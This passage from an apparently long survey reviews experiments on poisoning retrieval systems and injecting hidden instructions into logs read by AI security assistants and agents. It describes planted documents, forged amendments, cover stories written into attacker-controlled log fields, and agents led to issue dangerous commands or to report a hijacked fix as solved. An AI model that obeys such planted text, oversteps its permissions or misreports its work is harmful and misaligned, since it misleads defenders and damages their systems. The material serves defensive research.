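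Unlike GRAGPoison, the attack did not claim that the false information was more recent. It used a story about where the rule applied instead, to make the comparison between text and graph fairer. The graph was also much denser, with about 1.9 relations per entity. A separate test used forged notices of a 2026 amendment to change three rules. In all 18 answers, the system repeated the false value and stated that this value had replaced the original. The scoring rule counted none of these as successful attacks because the answers still mentioned the old value.

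The thesis also tested defences against the graph attack. The most useful one removed text chunks from documents that were not on an approved list. It reduced the attack success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised the share of correct answers to poisoned questions from 42% to 86%. Another defence checked each sentence of an answer against the evidence it cited. The configurations that included this check also had low attack success rates, but they refused to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions.

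False claims could still reach the prompt despite the approved list. None of the answers in which the attack still succeeded cited a planted chunk, but when He examined the full prompts for two of these questions, the false claims were in the descriptions of entities and relations. LightRAG had written these descriptions when it built the graph and had not recorded which document each statement came from. The wording of a genuine amendment missing from the approved list also appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of 16 questions.

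A security team that finds a forged report in a graph-based system may therefore need to rebuild the affected parts of the graph as well as delete the document. Otherwise, any false statements that the language model has already copied into descriptions and summaries could continue to affect answers.

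## Attack experiments on security forums, vendor documents and intrusion-detection knowledge bases

The cybersecurity questions in the GraphRAG experiments came from documents that followed fixed templates. Tests on forum posts, product manuals, attack descriptions and operating rules have given less uniform results. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents among security forum posts. In *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025) changed words in the attack descriptions that an intrusion-detection assistant retrieves. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, which is further from threat intelligence, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) added false rules to a system that directs military drones and robots.

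Their success rates are not comparable, because the attackers had different access and the researchers measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | Attacker's access | Outcome measured | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thornton, pilot | Can add documents; knows the likely queries and the embedding model, or a similar one | Retriever selects both planted documents for the target query, but rarely for others | 9 attacks on each of two collections |
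| Thornton, larger tests | Same | Same | 50 attacks on forum posts, 25 on Wikipedia |
| Thornton, vendor documents | Same | Retriever selects the planted documents | 3 scenarios |
| Thornton, answers | Planted documents go straight into the prompt | Answer contains the harmful instructions | 15 scenarios on each of five models |
| Ikbarieh and colleagues | Can replace entries in the knowledge base | Quality of the advice, out of 10 | 28 attack classes, with 18 distinct descriptions |
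| Solanki and colleagues | Can add rules; knows the embedding model and the rule categories | At least one false rule reaches the prompt | 20 prompts, 60 genuine rules |

### Pairs of documents on a security forum

Thornton planted pairs of documents among 67,941 from Security Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site. The first document in each pair, called the sleeper, is mostly ordinary advice on a subject such as access control, with a few phrases that link it to the second. The second, called the trigger, begins with similar advice and then gives harmful instructions, such as switching off authentication checks during an emergency. Thornton split the attack across two documents because a single document would have to rank high for the target query and low for all others, and those aims conflict.

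An optimisation method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient then swapped words to move each document's embedding closer to some texts and further from others. It changed at most 15% of a document and rejected wording that a small language model scored as too improbable.

Thornton defines three measures:

- Co-retrieval: both documents are among the top *k* results for the target query.
- Stealth: the planted documents appear for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.
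- Overall success: the attack achieves both co-retrieval and stealth.

None of these measures depends on what the generator writes. The target queries are also unusual for a security team because they ask for something improper, such as how to bypass a company's authentication. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of whether planted text can draw out harmful instructions than a test of false intelligence.

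The pilot had three scenarios with three trials each, and the retriever returned ten documents.

| Collection and scenario | Co-retrieval | Stealth | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum: bypassing authentication | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Forum: stealing data | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Forum: overriding a model's instructions | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Forum, total | 4 of 9 (44.4%) | 6 of 9 (66.7%) | 1 of 9 (11.1%) |
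| Wikipedia, total | 9 of 9 (100%) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The 66.7% stealth rate on the forum overstates how well the attacks worked, because documents that are never retrieved count as stealthy. In five of the six stealthy attacks, the retriever did not select both documents for the target query either. Only one of the nine attacks succeeded overall, which gives the 11.1% success rate. Even if the nine trials were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%.

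A larger test on the forum posts ran 50 attacks, with the retriever returning the top five results. It selected both documents in 19 attacks (38%) and at least one in 36 (72%). Three of the 19 (6% of all attacks) also met the stealth condition. The paper gives the stealth rate as 62% in one table and 48% in another. If retrieval and stealth were independent, about 9 to 12 attacks would have achieved both, so the count of three supports Thornton's view that the two aims conflict. Wording that brings a document closer to one security question tends to bring it closer to others.

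In Thornton's tests on Wikipedia text, the retriever selected both planted documents for the target query every time. Thornton still reports no successful attacks in the pilot or in a further 25 trials, and concludes that the collection itself acts as a defence. The attacks failed only because the planted documents also appeared for harmless queries, 92 to 100% of them in the larger test. This probably happened because Wikipedia has few competing pages on such subjects, and the 25 trials used a sample of only 2,000 articles. Wikipedia was therefore the easier target for an attacker who wanted to change one answer and did not mind being noticed.

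### From retrieval to a changed answer

Thornton separately tested how five models answered a prompt containing the planted documents and five genuine ones. An automatic comparison counted an attack as successful if the answer matched patterns or shared enough words with the harmful text. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each answer was unsafe.

| Model | Successful attacks | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
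| GPT-5.3 | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 7% |
| Llama 4 | 93% | 93% |

The automatic comparison found that Claude gave harmful instructions in nine of 15 cases, but the judge found only one of its answers unsafe. Thornton attributes this to Claude acknowledging the retrieved text without giving usable instructions. If so, the automatic comparison has the same flaw as the string matching that Dahal and Xiong criticised. For GPT-4o, the judge instead found more unsafe answers than the comparison did. The first four models in the table differ by only two successful attacks, so their ranking means little.

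Thornton did not run retrieval and generation together, so nobody knows how many of the 50 forum attacks would have changed an answer. Multiplying the 38% co-retrieval rate by the models' success rates gives 18 to 35%, but the two tests used different scenarios. The sleeper alone never produced harmful output, which shows that the trigger is necessary. Thornton did not test the trigger alone. If it works without the sleeper, an attack does not need co-retrieval, and 38% is too low an estimate of the risk.

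### Keyword search as a defence

Thornton's main defence combines vector search with keyword search. For a query *q* and document *d*, the score is

score(*q*, *d*) = *α* · *v*(*q*, *d*) + (1 − *α*) · *b*(*q*, *d*)

where *v* is the vector similarity and *b* is the keyword score, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query. With *α* at 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, the retriever never selected both documents in any of the 50 attacks. Optimising the embedding does nothing to make a document contain the query's exact words.

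An attacker can respond by adding those words. Thornton tried 25 combinations of keyword density and search weighting, and all failed. None copied the whole question into the text, which PoisonedRAG does. A second attack, which optimised for both kinds of search at once, got both documents retrieved in all 25 trials at every setting. Its overall success rate was 20% with *α* at 0.7, 36% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.3.

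Thornton concludes that combined search still "significantly raises the attack bar", but this compares the new attack's overall success rate of 20 to 44% with the original attack's co-retrieval rate of 38%. From the old attack to the new one, co-retrieval rose from 38% to 100% and overall success rose from 6% to between 20% and 44%, so the new attack did better against the defended system than the old one had done against the undefended system. The smaller collection may explain part of this, because the new attack competed with 2,000 forum documents instead of 67,941. Thornton recommends setting *α* to 0.5 or lower, although the new attack was least successful at 0.7.

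Planted documents were also harder to detect among security posts than on Wikipedia. A filter for unusual words had an F1 score of 0.40 on Wikipedia but only 0.01 on the forum, where words such as "bypass" and "injection" are common. The best detector, which looked for documents that appeared mainly for sensitive queries, scored 0.63 on Wikipedia and 0.17 on the forum.

### Whether attacks carry over to another collection

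Thornton also planted documents in a collection of 156,777 technical documents from a large network-security vendor. Documents optimised for other collections failed in all three scenarios. After Thornton optimised them with the vendor system's embedding model, they ranked first or second in all three.

This suggests that attackers need to adapt their documents, but it doesn't show what they need to adapt them to. The vendor's text differed from the forum's in vocabulary and format, and the system also used a different embedding model (MiniLM instead of one from OpenAI). Either difference could explain the failures. There were also only three trials, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three one time in eight. The test measured only retrieval, so the adapted documents might not have changed any answers.

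Adapting the documents may not be difficult, because the vendor's documentation was public and so is the embedding model, MiniLM. An attacker who copies the question into the poisoned document, as in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, doesn't need to know the embedding model.

How a system prepares documents may also affect whether an attack works. *Confundo* (2026) points out that real systems do not index documents word for word, so published attacks can look much weaker on them than in the original tests. Security teams that use these attacks to test their own systems could wrongly conclude that they are safe. Thornton's planted documents were 300 to 350 tokens long, so a system like RAGIntel, which cuts text into 500-character pieces, would split each document into several. The piece with the harmful instructions might then lack the wording meant to get it retrieved. Pereira and colleagues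 found that splitting made almost no difference, but they used simpler passages built around the question's key terms.

### Changed words in descriptions of attacks

Ikbarieh and colleagues altered existing knowledge-base entries instead of adding documents. Their target was an assistant they had built earlier to protect connected devices. A conventional classifier first labels suspicious traffic, for example as port scanning (probing a device to find out which services it offers). The assistant then retrieves a short description of that attack and the specifications of the device that will apply the countermeasures. ChatGPT-5 Thinking uses the label, the traffic measurements and the retrieved text to write an analysis and recommend a response.

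The researchers could not inspect ChatGPT's internals, so they chose their word changes using a surrogate model that they could train and query freely. To build it, they had another model write 30 paraphrases of each of 18 attack descriptions, then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to name the attack from the text. It correctly classified 97% of 108 test paraphrases.

A program called TextFooler then found the words that most influenced BERT's classification. It replaced them with words of similar meaning, one at a time, until BERT classified the description as the wrong attack. It also checked that each new word was the same part of speech and that the meaning of the whole text stayed close to the original. The researchers then replaced the original descriptions in the knowledge base with the altered ones.

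The port-scanning description needed five changes, the fewest of any description. "Port" or "ports" became "interface" or "interfaces" three times, and "open" and "available" both became "exposed". BERT then classified the text as a description of vulnerability scanning. A network engineer might say the changes altered the meaning, because a port and an interface are different things.

Before the change, ChatGPT linked the traffic measurements to port scanning and recommended a tool for detecting it. Afterwards, it described the same measurements as a search for exposed interfaces. It left out the tool and gave fewer configuration details, though it still recommended sensible measures such as firewall rules. The human graders lowered its score from 10 to 8, and a judge model from 10 to 8.5.

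The table gives average scores out of 10 for all attack classes in two public collections of network traffic.

| Traffic collection | Graders | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | Judge models | 9.85 | 9.23 | −0.62 |
| Edge-IIoTset | Human experts | 9.73 | 8.69 | −1.04 |
| CICIoT2023 | Judge models | 9.69 | 8.62 | −1.07 |
| CICIoT2023 | Human experts | 9.67 | 8.43 | −1.24 |

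The attack made the assistant's advice somewhat worse, but did not make the assistant give an answer the attacker chose. It could hardly have hidden the type of attack the classifier had identified, because the prompt still contained the classifier's correct label.

Even the small decline is uncertain. The human experts were the researchers. The prompt template for the eight judge models put the original answer first and included the original description, which might have favoured an answer that used the same terms. The researchers also did not compare two answers to the same unaltered prompt, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between responses.

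It is also unclear whether the BERT surrogate helped. ChatGPT was not asked to classify the descriptions, so wording that confuses BERT may not confuse ChatGPT. The researchers also did not test random synonyms for comparison. An attacker who can replace entries could write false ones instead. Subtle changes make more sense if someone reviews the knowledge base, but the study did not test whether a reviewer would miss them.

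In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) measured the effect of altered wording more precisely. They gave models 31 threat reports and asked for the ATT&CK techniques in each, with no retrieval step. They altered the reports by adding plausible false claims, mixing in passages from unrelated reports, or rewriting sentences to describe the same behaviour without telltale terms and tool names. In their own system, ARBITRA, three fine-tuned models propose techniques and debate any that are not on all three lists. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

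| System | Original reports | False claims added | Unrelated passages added | Sentences reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.46 | 0.29 / 0.45 | 0.33 / 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.34 / 0.56 | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.50 | 0.32 / 0.51 |
| ARBITRA | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

The effects are modest compared with the models' ordinary errors. About two-thirds of the techniques GPT-5.5 listed were wrong even when it read the original reports, and false claims raised this to nearly three-quarters. Rewording reduced its recall by 5 percentage points. ARBITRA was more accurate throughout but lost 9 points of recall to rewording, because arguing over proposed techniques cannot recover one that no model proposed.

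### Attack traffic labelled as harmless

An intrusion-detection knowledge base can hold past traffic records instead of descriptions. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*. It finds labelled records similar to new traffic, and a language model uses them to classify that traffic. The attacker adds records of real attacks labelled as benign. Because the records' content is genuine, the retriever ranks them highly when a similar attack occurs.

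The researchers poisoned between 1% and 30% of a collection of about 2,000 records. The lower rates represent an external feed that an attacker partly controls, and the highest is a stress test. Their defence lowers the rank of any record whose embedding resembles another class more than its labelled class. With this defence, the system performed as well at 1% poisoning as it had without an attack, but at 30% it recovered only 57% of its original performance.

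That original performance was poor. On the same 499 samples, the undefended system had an F1 score of 0.27 averaged over the classes, compared with 0.68 for XGBoost, a conventional classifier. Few organisations would therefore rely on the system alone, even after a full recovery. The researchers recommend using it alongside a conventional classifier, mainly to explain alerts.

### A false rule that most queries retrieve

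Solanki and colleagues attacked a collection of 60 rules that tell a language model how to direct drones, ground vehicles and a robot guarding a set of gates. The rules cover workflow, the use of force and what each machine can do. For each operator command, the system retrieves three rules and passes them to the model.

The attacker does not know the operator's next command, so the researchers wrote each false rule to have an embedding near the average for all likely commands, much as Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed a passage at the average for a theme. The researchers filled the rules with words that appear in many commands, such as "gate", "drone" and "perimeter". Each false rule also sent all the machines to one gate, which would leave the other gates unguarded.

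A single false rule reached the prompt for 17 of 20 test commands (85%). With five false rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false, and adding more had little effect. One passage aimed at all queries had failed in the much larger collection that Ben-Tov and Sharif used.

The small collection and narrow subject explain much of the difference. All 20 commands were about guarding gates with the same few machines, and similarity scores were very close. For the command to secure all the gates, the false rule scored 0.844 and the best genuine rule 0.832. A SOC's collection of response procedures could be similarly small and repetitive, but threat-intelligence collections are usually much larger and more varied. The attacker also needed write access to the rules, which an outsider would not normally have.

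The paper says the attack corrupts mission decisions, but the 85% counts only false rules that reached the prompt. In one example, the prompt contained both a false rule and a genuine one requiring at least one machine at every gate. The reported rates do not show which rule the model followed.

The researchers' defence removes a rule if it looks unlike the genuine ones or is about equally close to all three categories. It caught all 24 false rules without flagging a genuine one. However, they set the threshold for the second check in a gap they had observed between genuine and false rules. Every false rule also mixed the categories in the way that check was designed to catch. They did not test false rules written in the style of a single category.

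A simpler defence might also have worked, which is to block any retrieved rule that isn't in a verified copy of the collection. The researchers already made this comparison to score the experiment. It would be practical for an organisation to do this for 60 internal rules, but not for threat feeds that change every hour.

### False write-ups about new vulnerabilities

The clearest evidence that planted security text can change a current model's decisions comes from vulnerability analysis. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested agents that use public write-ups to work out whether and how an attacker could exploit a flaw. For each case, they spent 30 to 60 minutes writing one plausible article containing a false technical claim, such as an invented protection against the attack. They counted the poisoning as successful only if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found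 only in the planted article.

They tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, on 11 real vulnerabilities.

| Vulnerabilities | Number tested | False claim adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Well documented: Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 3 | 0 |
| Disclosed after the model's training data ended | 8 | 7 |

This supports the earlier argument that attackers have an advantage when threats are new. The seven flaws had severity scores between 8.8 and 10 out of 10, and a vulnerability team that believed an invented protection was real might delay an urgent patch. The exception was a flaw in Redis, a widely used database. An older Claude model accepted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 rejected the claim using its own knowledge of the software.

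Park and colleagues also used 11 hacking challenges to study how agents treat a false claim once they have retrieved it. In some tests they gave the agent the article containing the claim, while in others the agent had to find it among 8,651 write-ups using combined vector and keyword search. The false article often ranked at or near the top, so attacks failed more often because the agent rejected the claim than because the retriever missed the article. In one challenge, the agent retrieved the article but rejected it after finding code that contradicted it.

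The researchers sort claims by how an agent could check them:

- Code-verifiable claims, which the agent can check against the source code or configuration in front of it. Agents almost always rejected false ones.
- Knowledge-verifiable claims, which the agent can judge only from its training. Newer models rejected some that older ones accepted.
- Runtime-dependent claims, which concern how external software behaves when it runs. Agents almost always accepted false ones.

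The pattern is plausible, but the classification does not independently predict the results. The researchers assigned levels to the real vulnerabilities based partly on whether the model had accepted the claim. In some tests, they also made the attack easier by withholding correct write-ups. Under those conditions, Claude adopted the false claim in all five challenges tested, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did so in all nine.

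Providing competing sources helped. Telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not also reduced adoption from 100% to about zero in five challenges. In those challenges, the agent could fall back on source code, which a defender may not have for a newly disclosed flaw in a commercial product. None of the agents tried to settle a runtime-dependent claim by checking the exact software version or running a test.

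## Experiments with instructions hidden in logs and alerts

In the experiments described so far, the attacker had to add or change a document in the knowledge base. An attacker can put text in logs without such access, just by sending traffic. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the string that identifies the visitor's browser, and visitors can put almost any text in either. A login service records the user name someone tried, even if no such user exists. When a SOC's assistant reads these records, the attacker's text enters its prompt, including any instructions it contains (indirect prompt injection).

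The intruder also doesn't have to guess what an analyst will ask. The request that carries the hidden text can itself trigger the alert, in which case the SOC's detection rules bring the text to the model. Blocking the request may not help, because firewalls log what they block.

### How much an outsider can write

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes three demonstrations by a consultant at the security company, each on a different, unnamed model. The consultant hid instructions in the browser string of a web request, the user name of a failed remote login, and the user and domain names of a failed Windows login. Each time, the model's summary gave a false source address. In the Windows case, it also named a payroll computer as the origin, which could send analysts to the wrong machine.

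Windows event logs had ample room for such text. The Windows documentation limited user names to 20 characters, but the event log kept all 120 that the consultant entered, plus another 120 in the domain field. Microsoft decided this did not need an immediate fix. In *Log poisoning in AI agents*, Kerkhofs (2026) found that outsiders could write nearly 15 KB, or several pages of text, into the logs of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that connects to its user's email and computer.

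### Four kinds of hidden text

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such attacks work, which single demonstrations don't show. They used synthetic logs, with 200 records per condition, 120 of them malicious. They generated the records from templates for attacks such as SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web request) and added hidden text to one attacker-written field of each malicious record. GPT-4o mini then labelled the event, summarised it or recommended a response.

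The researchers compared four kinds of hidden text:

- a direct command to disregard earlier instructions and call the event benign
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that appears to come from a SOC administrator
- an imitation of the log's structure, so that the record seems to end and a benign verdict seems to follow
- a command made to look like encoded data.

With no defence, the prompt contained the log fields as plain text. In the simplest defence, the prompt marked the start and end of each field and labelled the contents as data, not instructions. The other two defences also used this marking. One replaced suspicious phrases before they reached the model, and the other restricted the output to fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, except for the imitation of encoded data, which never worked.

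| Task | Hidden text | No defence | Marked fields | Marked fields and phrase filter | Marked fields and fixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Labelling | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
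| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with marked fields, 13.2% with the phrase filter and 11.8% with fixed output. These averages understate the danger because two of the four kinds of text hardly ever worked. For the other two, false authority and imitated structure, the average was 50.5% without a defence and 23.5% with fixed output. An attacker who knew which kind suited each task would succeed more often.

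The ranking of the defences also depends on the attack. Marking the fields cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labelling from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed output raised it to 33%. With error margins of 7 to 9 percentage points, that increase is too large to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the model still reads the false claim before it picks a label. This explains why fixed output might not help, but not why adding it made the attack succeed more often.

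The researchers did not test malicious records without hidden text, so the model's ordinary error rate is unknown. GPT-4o mini recognised every record with a direct command as suspicious or malicious, which suggests that the rate was low for labelling. But a clumsy command may itself make a record look suspicious, so these results are not a reliable baseline.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in another benchmark, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them adversarial. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. Besides hiding activity, the attacker's goals included raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Pandey and Bhujang.

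Karanjai and colleagues also split an instruction across several log entries so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it. This attack, which relies on the model combining the pieces, succeeded 76.4% of the time. When input filters, a stricter prompt and output checks were used together, 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

### Why summaries are easier to distort

An attacker who wants an event ignored needs one particular answer from a model that chooses between a few labels. If the model writes a summary, the attacker can also benefit from changing which evidence it includes or how serious the event sounds. When Pandey and Bhujang tested injected instructions that imitated the log's structure, with no defence in place, they counted 96% of summaries as successful attacks, but none explicitly labelled the event benign. The model had left out the attack, played it down or written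 that no action was needed. A monitoring tool that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

The researchers' example of a successful attack doesn't quite fit this account, because its summary states that the event was classified as benign. The scoring rules also differ between tasks, since a summary can count as a failure in more ways than a label can. This difference probably explains only a small part of the gap. The model rarely downgraded an event without calling it benign, so a broader rule for labelling would have added less than 8 percentage points.

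Limiting the model to prewritten sentences did not fully protect its summaries. It still picked a reassuring sentence for 38% of the records with imitated structure.

A stricter format worked better in tests on forensic agents, which examine computers after a suspected break-in. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima (2026) hid text in a scheduled task (a program set to run at certain times) on a compromised Windows computer. The text was meant to make the agent report that it had found no threat. This attack required control of the computer, not just the ability to send it traffic. Nakajima ran the attack 50 times on each of four models with four versions of the analyst's request.

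| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with fixed JSON format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The request required the agent to list reasons, indicators and notable tasks in JSON, a structured data format. Nakajima credits the format for the low rates in the first row. But the request also included step-by-step instructions on what to look for, which may have helped as much as the format. The hidden text was an instruction to write a plain sentence, which did not fit the JSON fields. Nakajima did not test whether an attacker who knew the format could succeed with text that did fit.

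### Wrong predictions from a simulated analyst

Pandey and Bhujang also built a program that simulates the model's answers, so that others could run the experiment without paying for access to a model. It decides each case by a fixed calculation that uses success rates from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted the measured rates poorly. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.22 for labelling, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for responses, and the average error was between 22 and 30 percentage points.

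The simulation's largest error was predicting that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in labelling without a defence, when the real rate was 0%. Literal commands to ignore instructions were among the strongest attacks in the earlier research, and developers have since trained models to resist them. The simulation was accurate for imitated structure in undefended summaries (95% predicted, 96% measured), but it underestimated how well this attack would work against the defences.

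The measured rates can also go out of date. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024, so its rates of 68% and 96% are no better a guide to the models of late 2026 than the older research was to GPT-4o mini.

### Which events the hidden text affects

Hidden text in a log works only when the model reads that record, which usually happens when someone investigates the intruder's own activity, whereas a poisoned threat report changes a fact for everyone who asks about it. The log attack is therefore selective without any effort from the attacker. Pandey and Bhujang added text only to malicious records and counted success only on those, so they did not measure this selectivity.

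When a model reads several records at once, an instruction hidden in one can affect how it describes the others. The consultant at LevelBlue hid an instruction to change the source address wherever it appeared, which could alter the model's account of other events in the same batch. Nakajima also demonstrated text that made an agent report a legitimate Windows task as malicious and invent reasons for that verdict.

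In a system that retrieves logs, the hidden text must also rank high enough to reach the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested a RAG log summariser with five small open models. The attack succeeded if the summary gave an attacker's email address as a contact for the incident, which happened in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%). With ten logs in the collection and one poisoned entry, it succeeded in 60.4% of runs. With 100 logs, the retriever never selected the single poisoned entry, so the attack always failed.

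With 50 logs and one poisoned entry, the entry reached the model every time but never changed the answer as intended. Repeating the poisoned entry among ten logs reduced the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the repetition made it look like noise.

These results come from only nine arrangements of logs, each run 50 times per model, so they provide little evidence of how the attack's success depends on the number of logs. Still, an analyst who narrows a search to a few suspicious records would create the conditions in which the attack worked best.

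### Agents that can run commands

Someone who checks the log can correct a misleading summary, but an agent with permission to change systems may act before anyone checks. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to find and repair faults. These agents are not SOC assistants, but they read similar records. Error messages often quote the input that caused the problem, so any user who can cause an error may be able to write text into the logs.

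Shah planted commands in 32 logs and other records, and used ten harmless records as controls. The commands included ones to grant extra permissions, copy data out, and download and run a program. The test software intercepted the commands, so none of them ran. Eight models from seven providers handled each record five times, with three versions of the agent's instructions. The "active" version allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, the "passive" one limited it to reporting them, and the "encouraged" one instructed it to carry out fixes directly.

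Shah measured both the hijack rate, which is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one, and the influence rate, which is the share of trials with any dangerous command. The table gives results for the active version.

| Model | Hijack rate | 95% confidence interval | Influence rate | Dangerous commands on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 79.9–91.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
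| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 45.7–61.7% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 44.5–60.4% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 25.9–41.0% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 10.4–22.2% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 7.3–17.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 4.9–14.2% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0–2.3% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column gives a baseline for the influence rates. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on poisoned ones, so its influence rate isn't evidence that the attack made it more dangerous overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied the planted command, but its hijack rate of zero doesn't mean the hidden text had no effect, because the model issued dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and never on harmless records.

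Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm either. Sonnet identified the injection in 115 of 160 trials, more than any other model except Opus. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then ran the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. GPT-4o resisted an obvious command in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure.

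The confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat 160 trials as independent when there were only 32 different records. If all five trials on each record had the same result, the upper limit for Sonnet would be about 11%, not 2.3%.

Telling agents not to carry out fixes cut the hijack rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, where it fell to 30.0% (interval 23.0–37.7%). But an agent that only reports can still recommend the planted fix to the person reading the report, and the hijack rate doesn't count those recommendations.

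Commercial filters for prompt injection missed nearly all of the 32 poisoned records. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none, while Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of agents' tool calls. The filters flagged the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log text, which suggests that timestamps and service names make a command look routine. Shah recommends instead checking what the agent is about to do and requiring human approval for any command that changes a system.

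Demonstrations in August 2026 showed that Sonnet's hijack rate of zero depended heavily on the test. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how researchers at Tenet, which sells protection against misbehaving agents, put hidden text in web requests that Cloudflare's firewall blocked and logged. When a user asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent redirected the organisation's web domain to the attacker and reported the problem as solved. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that this worked 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6.

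The same model could give such different results because LogJack used a fixed set of texts and counted only exact copies of the planted command. Tenet also had one AI agent devise an attack on another, and the attacking agent used the wording of each refusal to find a request that the target would accept.

The Cloudflare attack needs an agent that can both read the logs and change the domain's settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations whose setup might be vulnerable, including six in the Fortune 500. It also demonstrated attacks through two other monitoring services, Datadog and Sentry, using access keys that site owners had left exposed. SC Media reports that Tenet worked with the companies involved to fix what it could, but that the services cannot remove the underlying weakness on their side.

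### Cover stories and newer models

Tests on synthetic logs don't show whether hidden text would reach a model intact, because real log systems shorten, rename and reformat fields. Seymour examined this at Salesforce in *Poisoning the SOC* by cataloguing the attacker-written fields that survive when logs enter a production SIEM. Seymour found that some everyday log fields can carry injected text to the agents that read them.

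*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. Canale tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 on alerts from a simulated company network. Fixed instructions in attacker-written fields had almost no effect, causing Flash-Lite to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none. Canale then had another model write the hidden text, see whether the triage model closed the alert, and try again if it didn't.

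The texts that worked described the intruder's activity as approved maintenance or a routine system check instead of giving instructions. Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases without hidden text. These cover stories made it close 22% of the remaining 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without hidden text and 17% of the other 24 after one cover story. Three further attempts did not raise that share.

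An intruder normally can't see a SOC's verdicts, so the first-attempt rates are probably more realistic, unless the intruder can rehearse on the same model. Telling the model to treat every field as data offers little protection, because a cover story is false data, like the false claims in poisoned threat reports.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. One rule let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection system's risk score was below 0.9. This cut the success rate of cover stories from 56% to 30% with Flash-Lite and from 17% to 8% with Gemini 4. A complete system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so 102 of 127 detected attacks reached a person whatever the model concluded.

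Canale then aimed cover stories at seven of the other attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks had raised another alert that the intruder's text could not reach. Seven cases are too few to show that the system is safe. On newly simulated networks with no cover stories, Gemini 4 left no alert for 4 of the 23 attacks it had to decide on.

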